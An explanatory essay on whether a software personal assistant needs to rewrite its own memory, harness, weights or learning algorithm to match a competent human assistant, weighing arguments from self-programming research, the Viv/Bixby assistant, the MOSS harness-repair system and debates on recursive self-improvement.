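# Do human-level personal assistants need software that rewrites itself?

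## What the question asks

A software personal assistant is a program that handles one person's varied errands and office work over weeks and months. Some builders and researchers have argued that an assistant as capable as a good human one must write and revise its own algorithms. Others answer that people are competent assistants without redesigning their own minds. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean. "Rewriting itself" can mean anything from saving a note to inventing a new way of learning, and "as capable as a human" can mean doing the job well on the first day or throughout the first year.

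### The human standard

O*NET OnLine, a US government-backed database of jobs, lists the tasks of executive assistants in *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*. They include managing schedules, making travel arrangements, answering routine letters, preparing agendas, compiling research for boards and looking for ways to improve office procedures. A few, such as greeting visitors, need a body. Much of the rest calls for discretion, and 73% of respondents reported "a lot of freedom" in deciding their tasks, priorities and goals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, which covers the wider occupation, lists good judgment as essential because assistants often make decisions on their employers' behalf.

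Most secretaries learn their duties over several weeks on the job, according to the same guide, and executive assistants typically need several years of related work first. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 87.2% of executive assistants' jobs required prior experience and 74.0% required on-the-job training, so at least 61% required both. Virginia Career VIEW's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*, which draws on O*NET data, lists training of up to a month for 39% of the occupation, one to three months for 25%, and longer for about 31%.

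Much of what a new assistant learns is about the executive they work for. Eth Lloyd, who worked as an assistant for 30 years, describes how an assistant named Lynda starts with a new executive. Lynda learns which appointments to accept, which to pass on and which need the executive's decision. She finds out which airlines and seats the executive prefers, and whether a school drop-off rules out meetings before 9am. The two of them settle such things in a daily meeting of no more than half an hour, and the executive may hand over some of the email once trust has grown. Lynda once took on two new executives with very different working styles and adapted to each, so some of what she learned about one was no use with the other.

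*Human-level* here means doing this work about as well as a competent human assistant, including getting better at it with experience of the employer. A program that performed superbly on its first day but no better in its sixth month would fall short. The standard covers only this work, so skill in physics or mathematics is neither required nor sufficient.

Researchers who build tests for software assistants have arrived at similar requirements. In an example from *π-Bench* (2026), a user asks for help planning a trip, and a strong assistant uses the budget and destinations discussed in a session three weeks earlier. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) also requires an assistant to infer preferences the user has never stated. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) add in *HorizonBench* that preferences change. Their test generates six months of conversation in which the user mentions a life event but never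 states the new preference that follows from it. They conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user prefers now are separate capabilities, so an assistant with a perfect record of old statements could still get the user's current preferences wrong.

### The parts of a current assistant

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, reduce the construction to one line: an agent is a language model plus a harness. The model is a neural network that reads and writes text. Its *weights* are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at one time. Within it the model can improve at a task from examples, corrections or facts with no change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. When a new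 session starts with an empty window, that improvement is gone.

The *harness* is the ordinary program code around the model. It gives the model tools, stores its files and passes messages. To make up for what the model doesn't retain, it also keeps *memory*, which consists of notes about the user and past work that the harness reads back into the context window. OpenClaw is an assistant used through WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging apps. Its notes are plain text files, and according to its documentation, "there is no hidden state".

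A *skill* is a stored file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a class of tasks. In the open format described in Agent Skills' *What are skills*, the agent starts with only each skill's name and description and opens the full instructions when a task matches. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes the same arrangement for its assistant, Claude. Some researchers use the word for any reusable improvement, wherever the system keeps it, but in products it usually means a file.

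Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put these parts into a notation that helps with what follows. An agent *A* is a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for everything around them: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Experience changes the agent through an update rule *U*. In simplified form,

*A*′ = *U*(*A*, *e*),

where *e* is the record of what happened and *A*′ is the agent afterwards. The contents of the context window during a task are not part of *A*, because the agent normally drops them when the task ends. *Self-modification* is a lasting change that a system makes to itself and that alters how it handles later tasks, so it has to show up in *A*′ or in *U*. The rule *U* is the *learning algorithm*: the way experience changes a system, as distinct from what the system has learned.

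### Five levels of change

Software can write or alter software at five depths.

1. The assistant writes a program for one request, runs it and throws it away.
2. The assistant changes its stored memory or skills.
3. The assistant edits the source code of its harness.
4. The assistant changes its weights.
5. The assistant changes its learning algorithm or its architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network.

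Throwaway programs (level 1) are on the list because people readily describe them as software that writes itself, and Viv, an assistant from some of the creators of Siri, worked in roughly this way. Strictly speaking, they are not self-modification. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats a program that solves the current task as a product of the agent, and as a change to the agent only if the agent keeps it and uses it in later work.

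If the assistant keeps it, the change is to memory and skills (level 2). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Voyager, an agent in the game Minecraft that wrote, tested and stored small programs for later use. Its library of programs grew without any change to the model.

At the harness (level 3), the assistant edits the code that governs every task. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent revises the entire source code that runs it, including its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), its tools and its handling of context. Even this fairly radical design keeps the model frozen, along with a small outer interface that calls the model, executes commands and records each run. The border with level 2 is fuzzy, since a skill may contain scripts and a new tool is also code. Zhou and colleagues group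 new tools with memory and skills because a tool adds an operation without changing how the system organises its work. This grouping seems sensible.

Changes to the weights (level 4) are slower and more expensive, but they can affect everything the model does. They don't necessarily last longer than other changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes methods that adjust the weights during use for a single session, whereas a line in a notes file can stay for years. Researchers have mostly worked on the shallower levels. Of the 108 methods for self-improving coding agents that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the harness or the organisation of work, and 14 change the weights.

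*Continual learning* means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing earlier learning. The term does not specify which part of the system changes, and researchers disagree about whether good notes are enough or the model's weights must change.

The learning algorithm (level 5) is *U* itself. Ren and colleagues point out that Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program got better with play, while its way of learning stayed as Samuel had written it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is at the opposite extreme. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it can prove that the change will raise its expected future reward.

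*Recursive self-improvement* is self-modification that makes a system better at making further improvements to itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this getting "better at getting better". It is distinct from level 5, though the two can overlap. An assistant that uses one skill to write others, and then improves that skill, has a modest recursive loop at level 2. An assistant that replaced its learning algorithm only once would have changed at level 5 with hardly any recursion.

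A system has a *fixed design* if its learning algorithm and program code (its harness) do not change in use, though its memory or weights may. An assistant with a fixed design can therefore take notes, collect skills and even retrain its weights.

### One mistake, followed through the levels

Suppose a user takes two children to school at 8:30 every weekday. The user hasn't put the trip in a calendar because it's a daily habit, so the morning looks free and the assistant books a 9:15 flight. The user complains and rebooks, but two weeks later the assistant makes the same mistake.

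The assistant could answer the complaint by writing a short throwaway program that fetches the day's fares, drops every departure before eleven and picks the cheapest of the rest. That booking would be right, but the assistant wouldn't keep the program, so next month's booking would be as likely to be wrong as the one that drew the complaint.

With memory, the assistant saves a note that says "school run on weekdays, no flights before eleven." With a skill, it saves a procedure for all bookings, which might check the school's holiday dates and allow for the journey to the airport. Neither method changes the model or the harness. Either method works as long as the saved text is in the context window, the model follows it, and it is still accurate. If the other parent takes over the school run in the spring and the user mentions this only in passing, the assistant will keep avoiding early flights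 even though the user's mornings are now free.

Perhaps the note exists, but the harness fails to load it during bookings. The assistant could then edit the harness to check every purchase against the user's commitments and refuse any that clash. This would also catch clashing train tickets and dentist's appointments. The model would be just as likely to overlook a clash, but its mistakes would do less harm.

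Changing the weights instead would mean training the assistant on its record of bookings and corrections until it tended to keep school mornings free without a note. It might also start to ask about other unwritten family duties. But when someone else takes over the school run, nobody can open the weights and delete a line. Zhou and colleagues observe that, with deeper changes in general, a lesson can influence more decisions and become harder to trace or reverse. The procedure that turned the corrections into new weights would stay the same.

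Changing the learning algorithm would not, by itself, change which flights the assistant books. The assistant might adopt a rule that lets it learn as much from one complaint as it used to learn from a hundred, or add a new kind of memory to its network. It would still have to learn about the school run, and about whatever it got wrong next, but it would learn faster.

### Changes by the developers

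The flights could also stop clashing because the company behind the assistant released an update that had the assistant ask every new user about regular commitments. The user would notice the same improvement, but the assistant would not have modified itself. The update would come from the *development loop*, the cycle in which a company, increasingly with AI's help, builds and releases improved versions of a product. Like a self-modifying assistant, developers can rewrite harnesses, retrain weights and invent learning algorithms. Self-modification differs in that the system that does the work changes itself, and does so while in use.

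AI's role in the development loop blurs this distinction but does not remove it. Anthropic wrote in an essay, cited by Chen and colleagues, that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Yampolskiy called improvement by human scientists together with their software "indirect" and reserved "direct" for a system that makes all the modifications itself. A copy of Claude that writes next year's harness at a company is part of the development loop, even if the assistant on the user's phone runs on the same model. Human approval does not determine whether a change counts as development or self-modification in use. If the assistant drafts a change to its own harness from its own experience, that is still self-modification in use, even when the user clicks "accept" to approve it.

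### Necessary, useful, or just quickest

"Do assistants need to rewrite themselves?" can mean asking whether rewriting is necessary, useful, sufficient or the quickest route, and each version calls for different evidence. A kind of change is necessary if no assistant could reach the human standard without it, so one human-level assistant that lacked it would refute the claim. It is sufficient if adding it to today's assistants would bring them to that standard. It is the quickest route if it would do so sooner than the alternatives.

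Usefulness is the easiest of these to measure. Zhou and colleagues define the expected gain from a change as the average of

*s*(*A*′, *q*; *B*) − *s*(*A*, *q*; *B*)

over tasks *q*, where *s* is the score and *B* is a budget of time and computing that both versions share. A positive result is evidence that the change helped on tasks of that kind. No result, however large, could show that the change was necessary, because the comparison is between an agent and its own earlier version and leaves out every other design that might have done as well.

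The answer can differ by level. Throwaway programs may be very useful for unusual requests, but they cannot be sufficient, because they leave nothing behind and the human standard includes improvement with experience. Some lasting change in what the assistant knows about its user is necessary almost by definition, since an assistant with fixed weights and no stored notes would start every session without anything it had learned about its user in earlier ones. The definition does not specify whether that knowledge should be stored in notes or in weights. Rewriting the harness might be the quickest way to fix a fault, because the assistant could make a patch tonight that a developer would make next month, but it could still be unnecessary, because the resulting code would be the same. Rewriting the learning algorithm is necessary only if two separate claims are both true: that existing algorithms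 cannot produce a human-level assistant, and that only the assistant itself could supply a better one in time.

Four positions result.

- The assistant must rewrite itself: nobody can foresee the variety of a real person's errands, so it has to write and revise its own algorithms as it works.
- A fixed design is enough: a capable model with good tools, notes and skills can do the job, much as people do it with the minds they have.
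- The assistant needs lasting learning but not rewriting: it must keep acquiring knowledge and skill on the job, and an unchanging learning algorithm can see to that.
- The assistant needs new algorithms, but developers can supply them: present methods of learning fall short, and better ones can arrive through the development loop.

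## The case that an assistant must rewrite itself

The argument that an assistant must rewrite itself is older than today's assistants, and no single author has made all of it. Some parts come from researchers who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, others from a start-up that built an assistant, and the newest part from engineers who repair assistants already in use. The strongest form of the argument has four premises.

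1. One person's errands are so varied, and change so unpredictably, that nobody can work out in advance how to do them all.
2. A system that runs only on procedures people wrote in advance will therefore fail at some of them.
3. Saving facts and instructions will not repair every failure, because some faults are in the code that runs the assistant or in the way it learns.
4. Nobody outside the assistant can make those deeper repairs for every user in time.

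If all four are true, an assistant as good as a competent human one has to write and revise its own algorithms while it works.

### Hand-written systems in a changing world

The most direct statement of the general argument is a journal editorial, *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) argue that hand-coding is unlikely to produce software with roughly a human's breadth of ability, because to cope with many kinds of task "a system must be able to modify itself in more fundamental ways" than traditional software can. Designers build for the world as they find it, and even a minor change that nobody predicted can make a hand-crafted system fail in unexpected ways.

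In the editorial, *self-programming* means that a system takes a goal and a set of basic actions, and composes those actions into a program that it predicts will reach the goal. Its designers supply the principles for composing programs, and the system works out the details from its own experience. The editorial distinguishes three depths. A shallow self-programmer only combines the actions its designers gave it. A deeper one also creates new basic actions, and the deepest can change the principles by which it combines and creates actions.

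Suppose an assistant can read a calendar, search for flights and send messages. At the shallowest level, it writes a program that reads the calendar, finds flights that fit and sends the user the best one. At a deeper level, it might build a new action, "find a free morning", and use it as a single step in later programs. At the deepest level, it might change how it writes programs, for instance by testing each new one on last month's bookings before relying on it.

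Thórisson and colleagues qualify the "must" in their editorial. They concede that a system free to program itself starts in a worse position than a traditional one, because more can go wrong, and that it may well do worse without strong guiding principles. They also doubt that "necessary" is the right word for the design features they compare, such as the ability to learn new things about one's own actions and goals. These features come in degrees, and having more of them makes a system more general.

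They do use the phrase "logical necessity" once, for the narrower claim that any system that improves its own basic abilities, such as its ability to acquire knowledge, must reprogram the code its designers wrote for that purpose. But this claim covers only systems that improve those abilities by themselves, and the dispute is about whether an assistant has to be such a system. The claim also assumes that the ability is in code, so that improving it means replacing the code. In a neural network, much of the ability to learn from new examples is in the weights, and training can improve it without changing the program that runs the network.

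The editorial rests on a contrast between software that people fully specify beforehand and software that composes its own programs. Thórisson and colleagues did not count most machine learning as self-programming, because they argued that adjusting the parameters inside a program does not compose a new program from actions. Their example was C4.5, which learns to sort inputs into classes but cannot adapt to inputs outside the limits its programmer set. The contrast described a lot of software fairly in 2012, but a modern language model fits neither side. Nobody wrote its behaviour as rules, and its weights normally stay fixed in use, yet when given a goal and a few tools, it can write a program that combines the tools. By the editorial's definition, this is the shallowest kind of self-programming, and a system with a fixed design can do it.

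Each act of self-programming needs another program to guide it, and Thórisson and colleagues accept in their editorial that this regress has to stop somewhere, so some part of the system stays fixed. Their disagreement with people who favour a fixed design is therefore about how much of the system can safely stay fixed, a narrower question than whether a system should be able to change.

### Better programmers than people

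Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had reached a similar conclusion. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued from the failings of programmers that "software should not be written by people". Omohundro used a standard formula to estimate that a million-line program would take 142 people three years, or about nine working lines per programmer per day. The code would also be unreliable. Omohundro recalled that fifteen researchers and graduate students had looked over a snippet of about 30 lines for some six months before anyone noticed a timing fault in it. Programmers also have to make some decisions too early, such as choosing how to store data before they know what the data will be like.

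The proposed replacement was a *self-improving system*, which would have a formal model of its own program and hardware. It would generate code, watch the code run, learn from the results and reason about possible changes to itself. It could alter every part of itself to perform better. Omohundro said no such system existed, though at least five groups were working on one.

People write software slowly and badly, which is a good reason to have machines write it. But that doesn't mean the program that books flights should also write the new code. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and this doesn't require any assistant to alter itself on a user's phone.

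Omohundro also claimed that any sufficiently powerful AI will come under "tremendous pressure to self-improve". A more capable system can reach almost any goal more easily, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to make itself more capable. But Omohundro predicted only a tendency, and an assistant could have it without needing to act on it to do its job well. He also pointed out that a system prevented from changing its source code could run improved code "in an interpreted fashion", meaning that the old program reads the new one as data and carries out its instructions. A skill file containing a script works in much the same way, which suggests that an assistant can acquire a good deal of new behaviour without any change to its harness.

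Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, extended the case from code to learning algorithms in *AI-GAs* (2019). He described most AI research as a "manual" project in two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention mechanisms or ways to prevent forgetting, one at a time, and then someone has to combine them. Clune listed dozens of blocks and expected more. Combining them might take a large team years, because a version of a block that works well with some blocks may work badly with others.

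The alternative is an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much of this as possible by itself. It would search for network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the tasks and environments in which its learners train. Clune's main evidence is the history of the field. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the rules by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole process, which worked better. Clune expected learned learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. The other evidence is evolution, a simple process that produced human minds and is therefore "the only approach that we are certain can work".

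Clune did not argue that the automated route was necessary. Clune thought it was more likely than the manual route to produce general AI first, but was highly uncertain, and thought the manual route would probably give society more useful systems in the near to middle term. The language models in current assistants combine the two routes, since people designed their architecture and training procedure, and training supplied nearly everything else.

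Clune's proposal is also hard to use as evidence that an assistant must rewrite itself, because most of the rewriting happens before the assistant exists. In one family of methods that Clune describes, an outer process adjusts a network's weights over many practice tasks. The finished network can then learn a new task through changes in its internal activity alone, with its weights unchanged. Clune compares the outer process to evolution and the network to an animal's brain. A related method, ANML, which Clune helped to develop, used an outer process to find a way for a network to learn 600 tasks in sequence without the usual overwriting of old ones. If a company ran such a search and shipped the result, its customers would get an assistant with a fixed design and a better learning algorithm that came from the development loop.

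### Viv and the number of combinations

Viv Labs applied the argument to personal assistants. Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Chris Brigham, three of Siri's creators, founded the company after leaving Apple. According to 9to5Mac's *Former Siri team working on radically new virtual personal assistant*, they complained that Siri could do only what somebody had explicitly programmed. In a 2016 interview for Popular Science's *An Exclusive Look Inside the Super-Secret AI Startup Viv*, Kittlaus said that at the other companies a product manager chose a new feature and a developer then wrote a command for it, usually by hand, and that "you can't scale that to the world".

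The number of ways to combine services was a bigger problem than the number of services. Cheyer gave an example in Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri*. Siri could look up where a user's sister lived and could give the weather in Boston, but it couldn't give the weather where the sister lived, because nobody had written the code to join the two.

*n* services can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 sets of three. Scientific American put Siri's range at a little over 20 subject areas. Viv had about 50 partners in mid-2016, and its founders hoped for thousands.

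| Services | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

If each combination took one hour to script, a hundred developers working 2,000 hours a year could cover the pairs among 1,000 services in two and a half years. The sets of three would take them about 830 years. Most of those sets are useless, since few people need a florist, a train timetable and an exchange rate in one request. But if one in a thousand were useful, the developers would still have some 166,000 scripts to write, and they wouldn't know beforehand which ones. One of the magazine's examples was a request for a wine that goes with lasagna and is on sale on the way to a brother's house. Answering it takes a shop's stock list, a route planner and a source of recipes.

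Viv's answer was *dynamic program generation*. Kittlaus described it as "software that's writing itself", according to the Daily Dot. He demonstrated it at a conference in New York in May 2016 by asking whether the temperature near the Golden Gate Bridge would be above 70 degrees after 5 p.m. the next day. According to Darrow (2016), in *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed 'Viv' and It's Scary Smart*, speech recognition turned the sound into words, and language software extracted what Kittlaus wanted. A program generator then drafted code to call the services the question needed, such as a weather service, a calendar or a time-zone converter, and to lay out the reply. The program had 44 steps, and Kittlaus said that Viv wrote it in ten milliseconds.

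The process looks more ordinary in a patent on the technology, *Dynamically Evolving Cognitive Architecture System Based on Third-Party Developers*. The system forms an intent from the user's words, then plans a chain of actions, each of which turns one kind of thing into another, ending with what the user wanted. For the sister's weather, one action could turn "my sister" into an address and another could turn the address into a forecast. Different outside companies can supply the two actions without knowing about each other. With this approach, a thousand services need about a thousand descriptions instead of 166 million scripts.

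People still wrote the parts that the system combined. In *How to Build a Samsung Bixby Capsule*, Kibbe (2018) used a later version of the technology to build an add-on that answers questions about commuter trains around San Francisco. Kibbe described the stations and schedules in a simple modelling language, defined a search action, wrote ordinary JavaScript to fetch the timetable and supplied sample questions. The system worked out the sequence of steps itself. The closest comparison Kibbe could think of was a database's "explain plan", the list of steps it has chosen for answering a query. Databases choose such steps for every query, and hardly anyone would describe them as rewriting themselves.

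Viv's programs were throwaway programs (level 1) on the five-level scale. The 44-step program answered one question about the weather and did not change how Viv would handle the next question. Popular Science reported that Viv would also keep a record of earlier exchanges, so that a user could change a dinner reservation later, which is memory (level 2). New abilities came through a development loop that involved many outside developers. Opus Research wrote in 2015 that Viv's capabilities would grow as developers added content to what Kittlaus called its "global brain".

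So the founders were right that nobody could script every combination, but their own product is the best evidence that an assistant can handle unscripted combinations without rewriting itself. Its planner could join services in ways that no person had planned, even though the planner itself didn't change. Oddly, Cheyer had previously been chief architect of CALO, an assistant project that, unlike the founders' later product, aimed for a system that would learn and improve "in the wild" with no changes to its code, according to UCLA Alumni's *Adam Cheyer, M.S. '93*.

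Samsung (2016) announced in October that it had agreed to buy Viv Labs. Two years later, it used Viv's technology as the basis for a new version of Bixby, its phone assistant, and for a set of tools for outside developers. In SlashGear's *Samsung opens Bixby to developers in scalable AI platform play*, Cheyer explained that "Developers describe the what", and the AI adds the how. By October 2019 more than 160 million devices could run Bixby, according to *Samsung Bixby Now on 160 Million Devices and New Features Launched* (2019).

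Bixby did not become the assistant Kittlaus had described. In October 2026 iMagazine's *Bixby oficjalnie po polsku* (2026) reported that Bixby on the Galaxy S26 phones now had the search engine Perplexity built in. Rao (2026), in *One UI 9.5 may bring AI agent capabilities to Bixby*, described a leaked version that can book hotels and schedule appointments in the background, possibly for release in early 2027. Google's Gemini app could already run background tasks on the same phones. Diaz (2026), in *'Galaxy Claw' rumors might push Samsung's Bixby out of the picture*, thought a rumoured separate personal AI for scheduled tasks might displace Bixby altogether. It would be unfair to blame program generation for all this. Kittlaus had said in 2016 that Viv needed both users and developers, and that it was competing with companies that already had a billion users. Still, ten years of Viv and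 Bixby give no sign that writing a new program for each request is enough to make a human-level assistant.

### Faults that notes cannot reach

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an assistant may plan well and still run inside faulty code. It presents a system that repairs the source code of assistants such as OpenClaw. According to the paper, most products that improve themselves in use change only text: skills, prompts, memory and workflow descriptions. These edits affect what the model does with its input, but not what the harness does before the model receives that input or after it replies.

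Suppose a user's sister and plumber both write on WhatsApp, and the harness files the sister's message in the plumber's conversation. The model then answers the wrong person. A note saying "be careful with the sister's messages" won't help, because the message is already in the wrong place when the model reads the note. Cai and colleagues list misrouted messages, automatic checks that run in the wrong order, corrupted session records and clashes between skills that run at the same time, and write that in these cases "the bug is not in the prompt text". They expect such faults to make up a larger share of failures as harnesses grow more complex, though they don't measure the share.

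This is the best support for the premise that saved facts and instructions cannot repair everything, and the premise seems right for faults of this kind. Cai and colleagues go further and claim four general advantages for changing source code instead of text. Two of them concern what the changes can do. First, programming languages are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can express any computation a computer can carry out, so changes to code can in principle produce any agent design. Second, an edit to the code can do whatever an edit to a prompt can do, while the reverse isn't true.

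Both claims are about what code can express, and neither helps anyone find the right edit. A larger set of possible changes also contains more useless ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that undirected changes to a large codebase rarely do any good, so they tie every repair to a specific batch of failures. Whether universality helps the argument at all is a question for theory. The harness and a skill differ less in expressive power than in access. A skill can contain a script, which may also be in a Turing-complete language, but the script runs only when the harness or the model calls it, so it can't intervene when a message goes astray.

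Their third advantage is certainty. A rule in code runs every time, whereas a written instruction works only if the model reads it correctly and complies. For the parent with the school run, a harness that blocks any purchase that clashes with a fixed commitment is safer than a written reminder to the model to look out for clashes. But this certainty covers only conditions that code can check, and no simple rule can tell whether a dinner with an investor matters more than a rehearsal. In the repair that Cai and colleagues use as their demonstration, one half blocks a troublesome kind of command, but the other half inserts a hint that the model then has to follow. Certainty is also unhelpful once a rule is out of date. When the other parent takes over the school run, a model might stop following an outdated note, but the rule in the harness will keep blocking early flights.

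The last advantage is that behaviour written into the harness's code keeps its effect as the assistant accumulates instructions. The model has to reread its prompts, skills and notes as it works, and it follows each one less closely as they pile up over weeks of use. Code in the harness doesn't compete for the model's attention. This matters a good deal for an assistant that is supposed to serve one person for years. It is a reason to put the most important rules in code, whether the assistant or its developers write it. Better selection of notes, or a model that handles long texts better, would shrink the advantage.

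MOSS itself relies on a control program that does not change. A background scan or an unhappy user flags conversations that went badly, and the system collects them into a batch. This program then takes the batch through seven stages, from locating the fault to a final verdict. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits the code. Temporary copies of the assistant replay the failed tasks on the new code, and the user has to approve the new version before it replaces the old one. If the new version then fails its health checks, the system restores the last version that worked.

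This still counts as self-modification of the harness (level 3) because it starts from the assistant's own record of failures, but the learning algorithm does not change. One possible verdict is that the underlying model has reached the limit of its ability, in which case no edit to the harness will help. MOSS can therefore support the claim that an assistant should be able to repair its own code, but not the stronger claim that it must invent new ways of learning.

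### Who could make the repair in time

A developer could make any edit to a harness that MOSS can. The case for necessity therefore depends on the premise that nobody outside the assistant can make the edits in time, and its proponents offer less evidence for this premise than for any other. Cai and colleagues are objecting to delay when they complain that failures "persist until the next human-driven update ships a fix". They add that the same failures recur from one user to the next, but if anything this favours the developers, because one central repair would reach everybody, while assistants that rewrite themselves would each have to find, test and get approval for their own.

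The premise is stronger for faults that only one user has. Someone might run an assistant across WhatsApp and Slack with a home-made add-on that tracks a family shop's stock, and a conflict between these might make the assistant drop every fourth order. The developers may never hear of the bug, or may have more important work than fixing a bug that affects one person. Cai and colleagues note that users want the particular problem they ran into fixed, and an assistant that can repair its own harness could fix it.

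Even here, such faults would make self-rewriting necessary only if they met three conditions. First, they would have to be common or serious enough to keep the assistant below the standard of a competent human. Second, the assistant would have to be unable to work around them at a shallower level. Often it could, for example by saving a skill that checks the day's orders against the shop's payment records each evening and enters whatever is missing. A message that the harness loses without a trace is harder to work around, because the assistant has no record from which to notice the loss. Third, the developers would have to be unable to offer a general remedy, such as a harness that logs every incoming message and checks that each one reached a conversation. A developer could write that check once, for all users, without knowing anything about the shop.

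## The case from human minds, and whether people rewrite their own thinking

If an office phone system loses messages, a human assistant reports the fault or starts checking the call log every evening. The assistant doesn't rebuild their own brain. People who think a fixed design is enough can generalise from examples like this one:

1. Some people do an assistant's work well and get better at it with experience.
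2. Those people do not redesign the algorithms with which they think and learn.
3. So a system can do the work well without redesigning its own algorithms.

The standard is a competent human assistant, so people can meet it by definition. There is disagreement over whether they do so without rewriting their own algorithms, and over how much we can infer about software from the brain.

### Where the argument comes from

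The parts of this argument come from a broader debate about whether AI will one day rapidly improve itself. Two come from researchers who expect that it will.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides any self-improving process into an improver and the material it works on. In *weak* self-improvement, the material grows while the improver stays roughly the same. Human knowledge has grown this way. Each discovery makes the next one easier, but people have made them all with "essentially constant brainware". In *strong* self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent, and Yudkowsky knew of no example of this in nature.

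People lack the access to their own minds that strong self-improvement would need. Yudkowsky pointed out that they can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons, and that they cannot observe or deliberately alter how they form memories, strengthen skills or distribute attention. A human assistant can decide to memorise an employer's favourite airline, but can't alter the memory process itself to make it store twice as much.

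Yudkowsky thought that a machine with such access would have a great advantage over people. But he thought it would have to be fairly intelligent first, because a weak system could understand and improve only small parts of itself. Until then, human programmers would do most of the work. He therefore called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

Nate Soares works at the same institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he writes that the big surprise of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to very capable general AI before it does much self-improvement. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, and it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build a small, clean program to take over improving itself. Deep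 learning instead produced a lot of intelligence by fairly brute-force methods, without much understanding. Soares still sees a decent chance that self-improvement will play an important early part. A reader replied that the institute had once intended to build a self-improving AI itself, which, if anything, gives Soares's concession more weight.

Third, as Tomasik notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, people have learned advanced mathematics, music, writing and programming without genetic change, and there is no sign that they have reached a limit. This weakens the argument that assistants must rewrite themselves to handle varied errands, since people manage budget airlines, shared calendars and visa forms with brains that didn't evolve for them.

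### What one example can settle

A competent human assistant is an existence proof, a case showing that the job can be done without redesigning one's own algorithms. One such case is enough to refute the claim that an assistant *must* do so. Supporters of self-rewriting can't easily reply that the example doesn't carry over to software because brains can do things no computer can. They expect a self-rewriting program to do the job, and that program would still run on a computer.

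We learn much less from the example about how to build an assistant. It shows that a good enough design exists, but not that today's language models have one. Yudkowsky's list of human advantages over the AI of 2002 included a hundred trillion connections between neurons working in parallel, years of experience in the real world and "an enormous base of evolved complexity". A fixed design with less of any of these might fail. The example also doesn't show that a fixed design is the quickest route, just as birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible but not that flapping wings were the best plan for an aircraft.

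The existence proof from human minds is about redesigning algorithms. It doesn't support an assistant that never learns, because human brains change with experience all the time, and a person with severe amnesia would struggle in the job. It also leaves open how much lasting learning an assistant needs.

### The objection from evolution

Human minds are the product of an enormous amount of redesign by evolution. Clune used evolution as evidence for letting an automated process design an AI. A supporter of self-rewriting might go further and argue that if the only known way to produce a general mind took billions of changes to its design, perhaps an assistant has to make changes like that too.

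But no individual mind made those changes. Evolution worked on populations over many generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, brain size relative to body size tripled over about five million years, and Tomasik guesses that no child in the human line was ever vastly more intelligent than its parents. Yudkowsky treats this process as weak self-improvement, because producing better brains did not make evolution any better at producing them. A human assistant benefits from these changes but adds nothing to them. For a software assistant, the equivalent of evolution is the development process, in which developers can change the design as radically and for as long as they like and still deliver an assistant whose design is fixed.

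The objection has more force as a warning about cost. A good design may exist and still be very hard to find. Here people have some advantages over evolution, which keeps a change only if it pays off immediately. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an eye that needs five parts, each of which depends on a separate gene that 20% of the population carries. The chance that one individual has all five is

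0.2⁵ = 1/3,125,

so a new organ that needs all its parts at once can hardly spread. A human designer can plan the five parts together and install them in one upgrade. On the other hand, Yudkowsky thought that evolution had probably put more total effort into the simpler levels of the brain than any reasonably sized programming team could. If developers turn out to be unable to match that effort by hand, they can automate the search, as Clune proposed.

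### The objection from culture

Another problem, which Tomasik raises, is that human achievements may come less from a flexible brain than from a vast stock of specialised methods that earlier people developed. Human genes may have changed little in the last 10,000 years, but culture, which Tomasik calls "the new genome", has changed a great deal through slow trial and error that resembles evolution. A random person isolated from society probably couldn't work out general relativity in a lifetime.

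François Chollet, who created the Keras software for deep learning, took this further in an essay that MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes at length. Chollet argued that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation: "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". An assistant's work fits this description quite well. Calendars, alphabetical filing, invoices and polite refusal letters are all inventions that few assistants could have come up with alone. If civilisation is the system that is really intelligent, then that system does rewrite its own methods.

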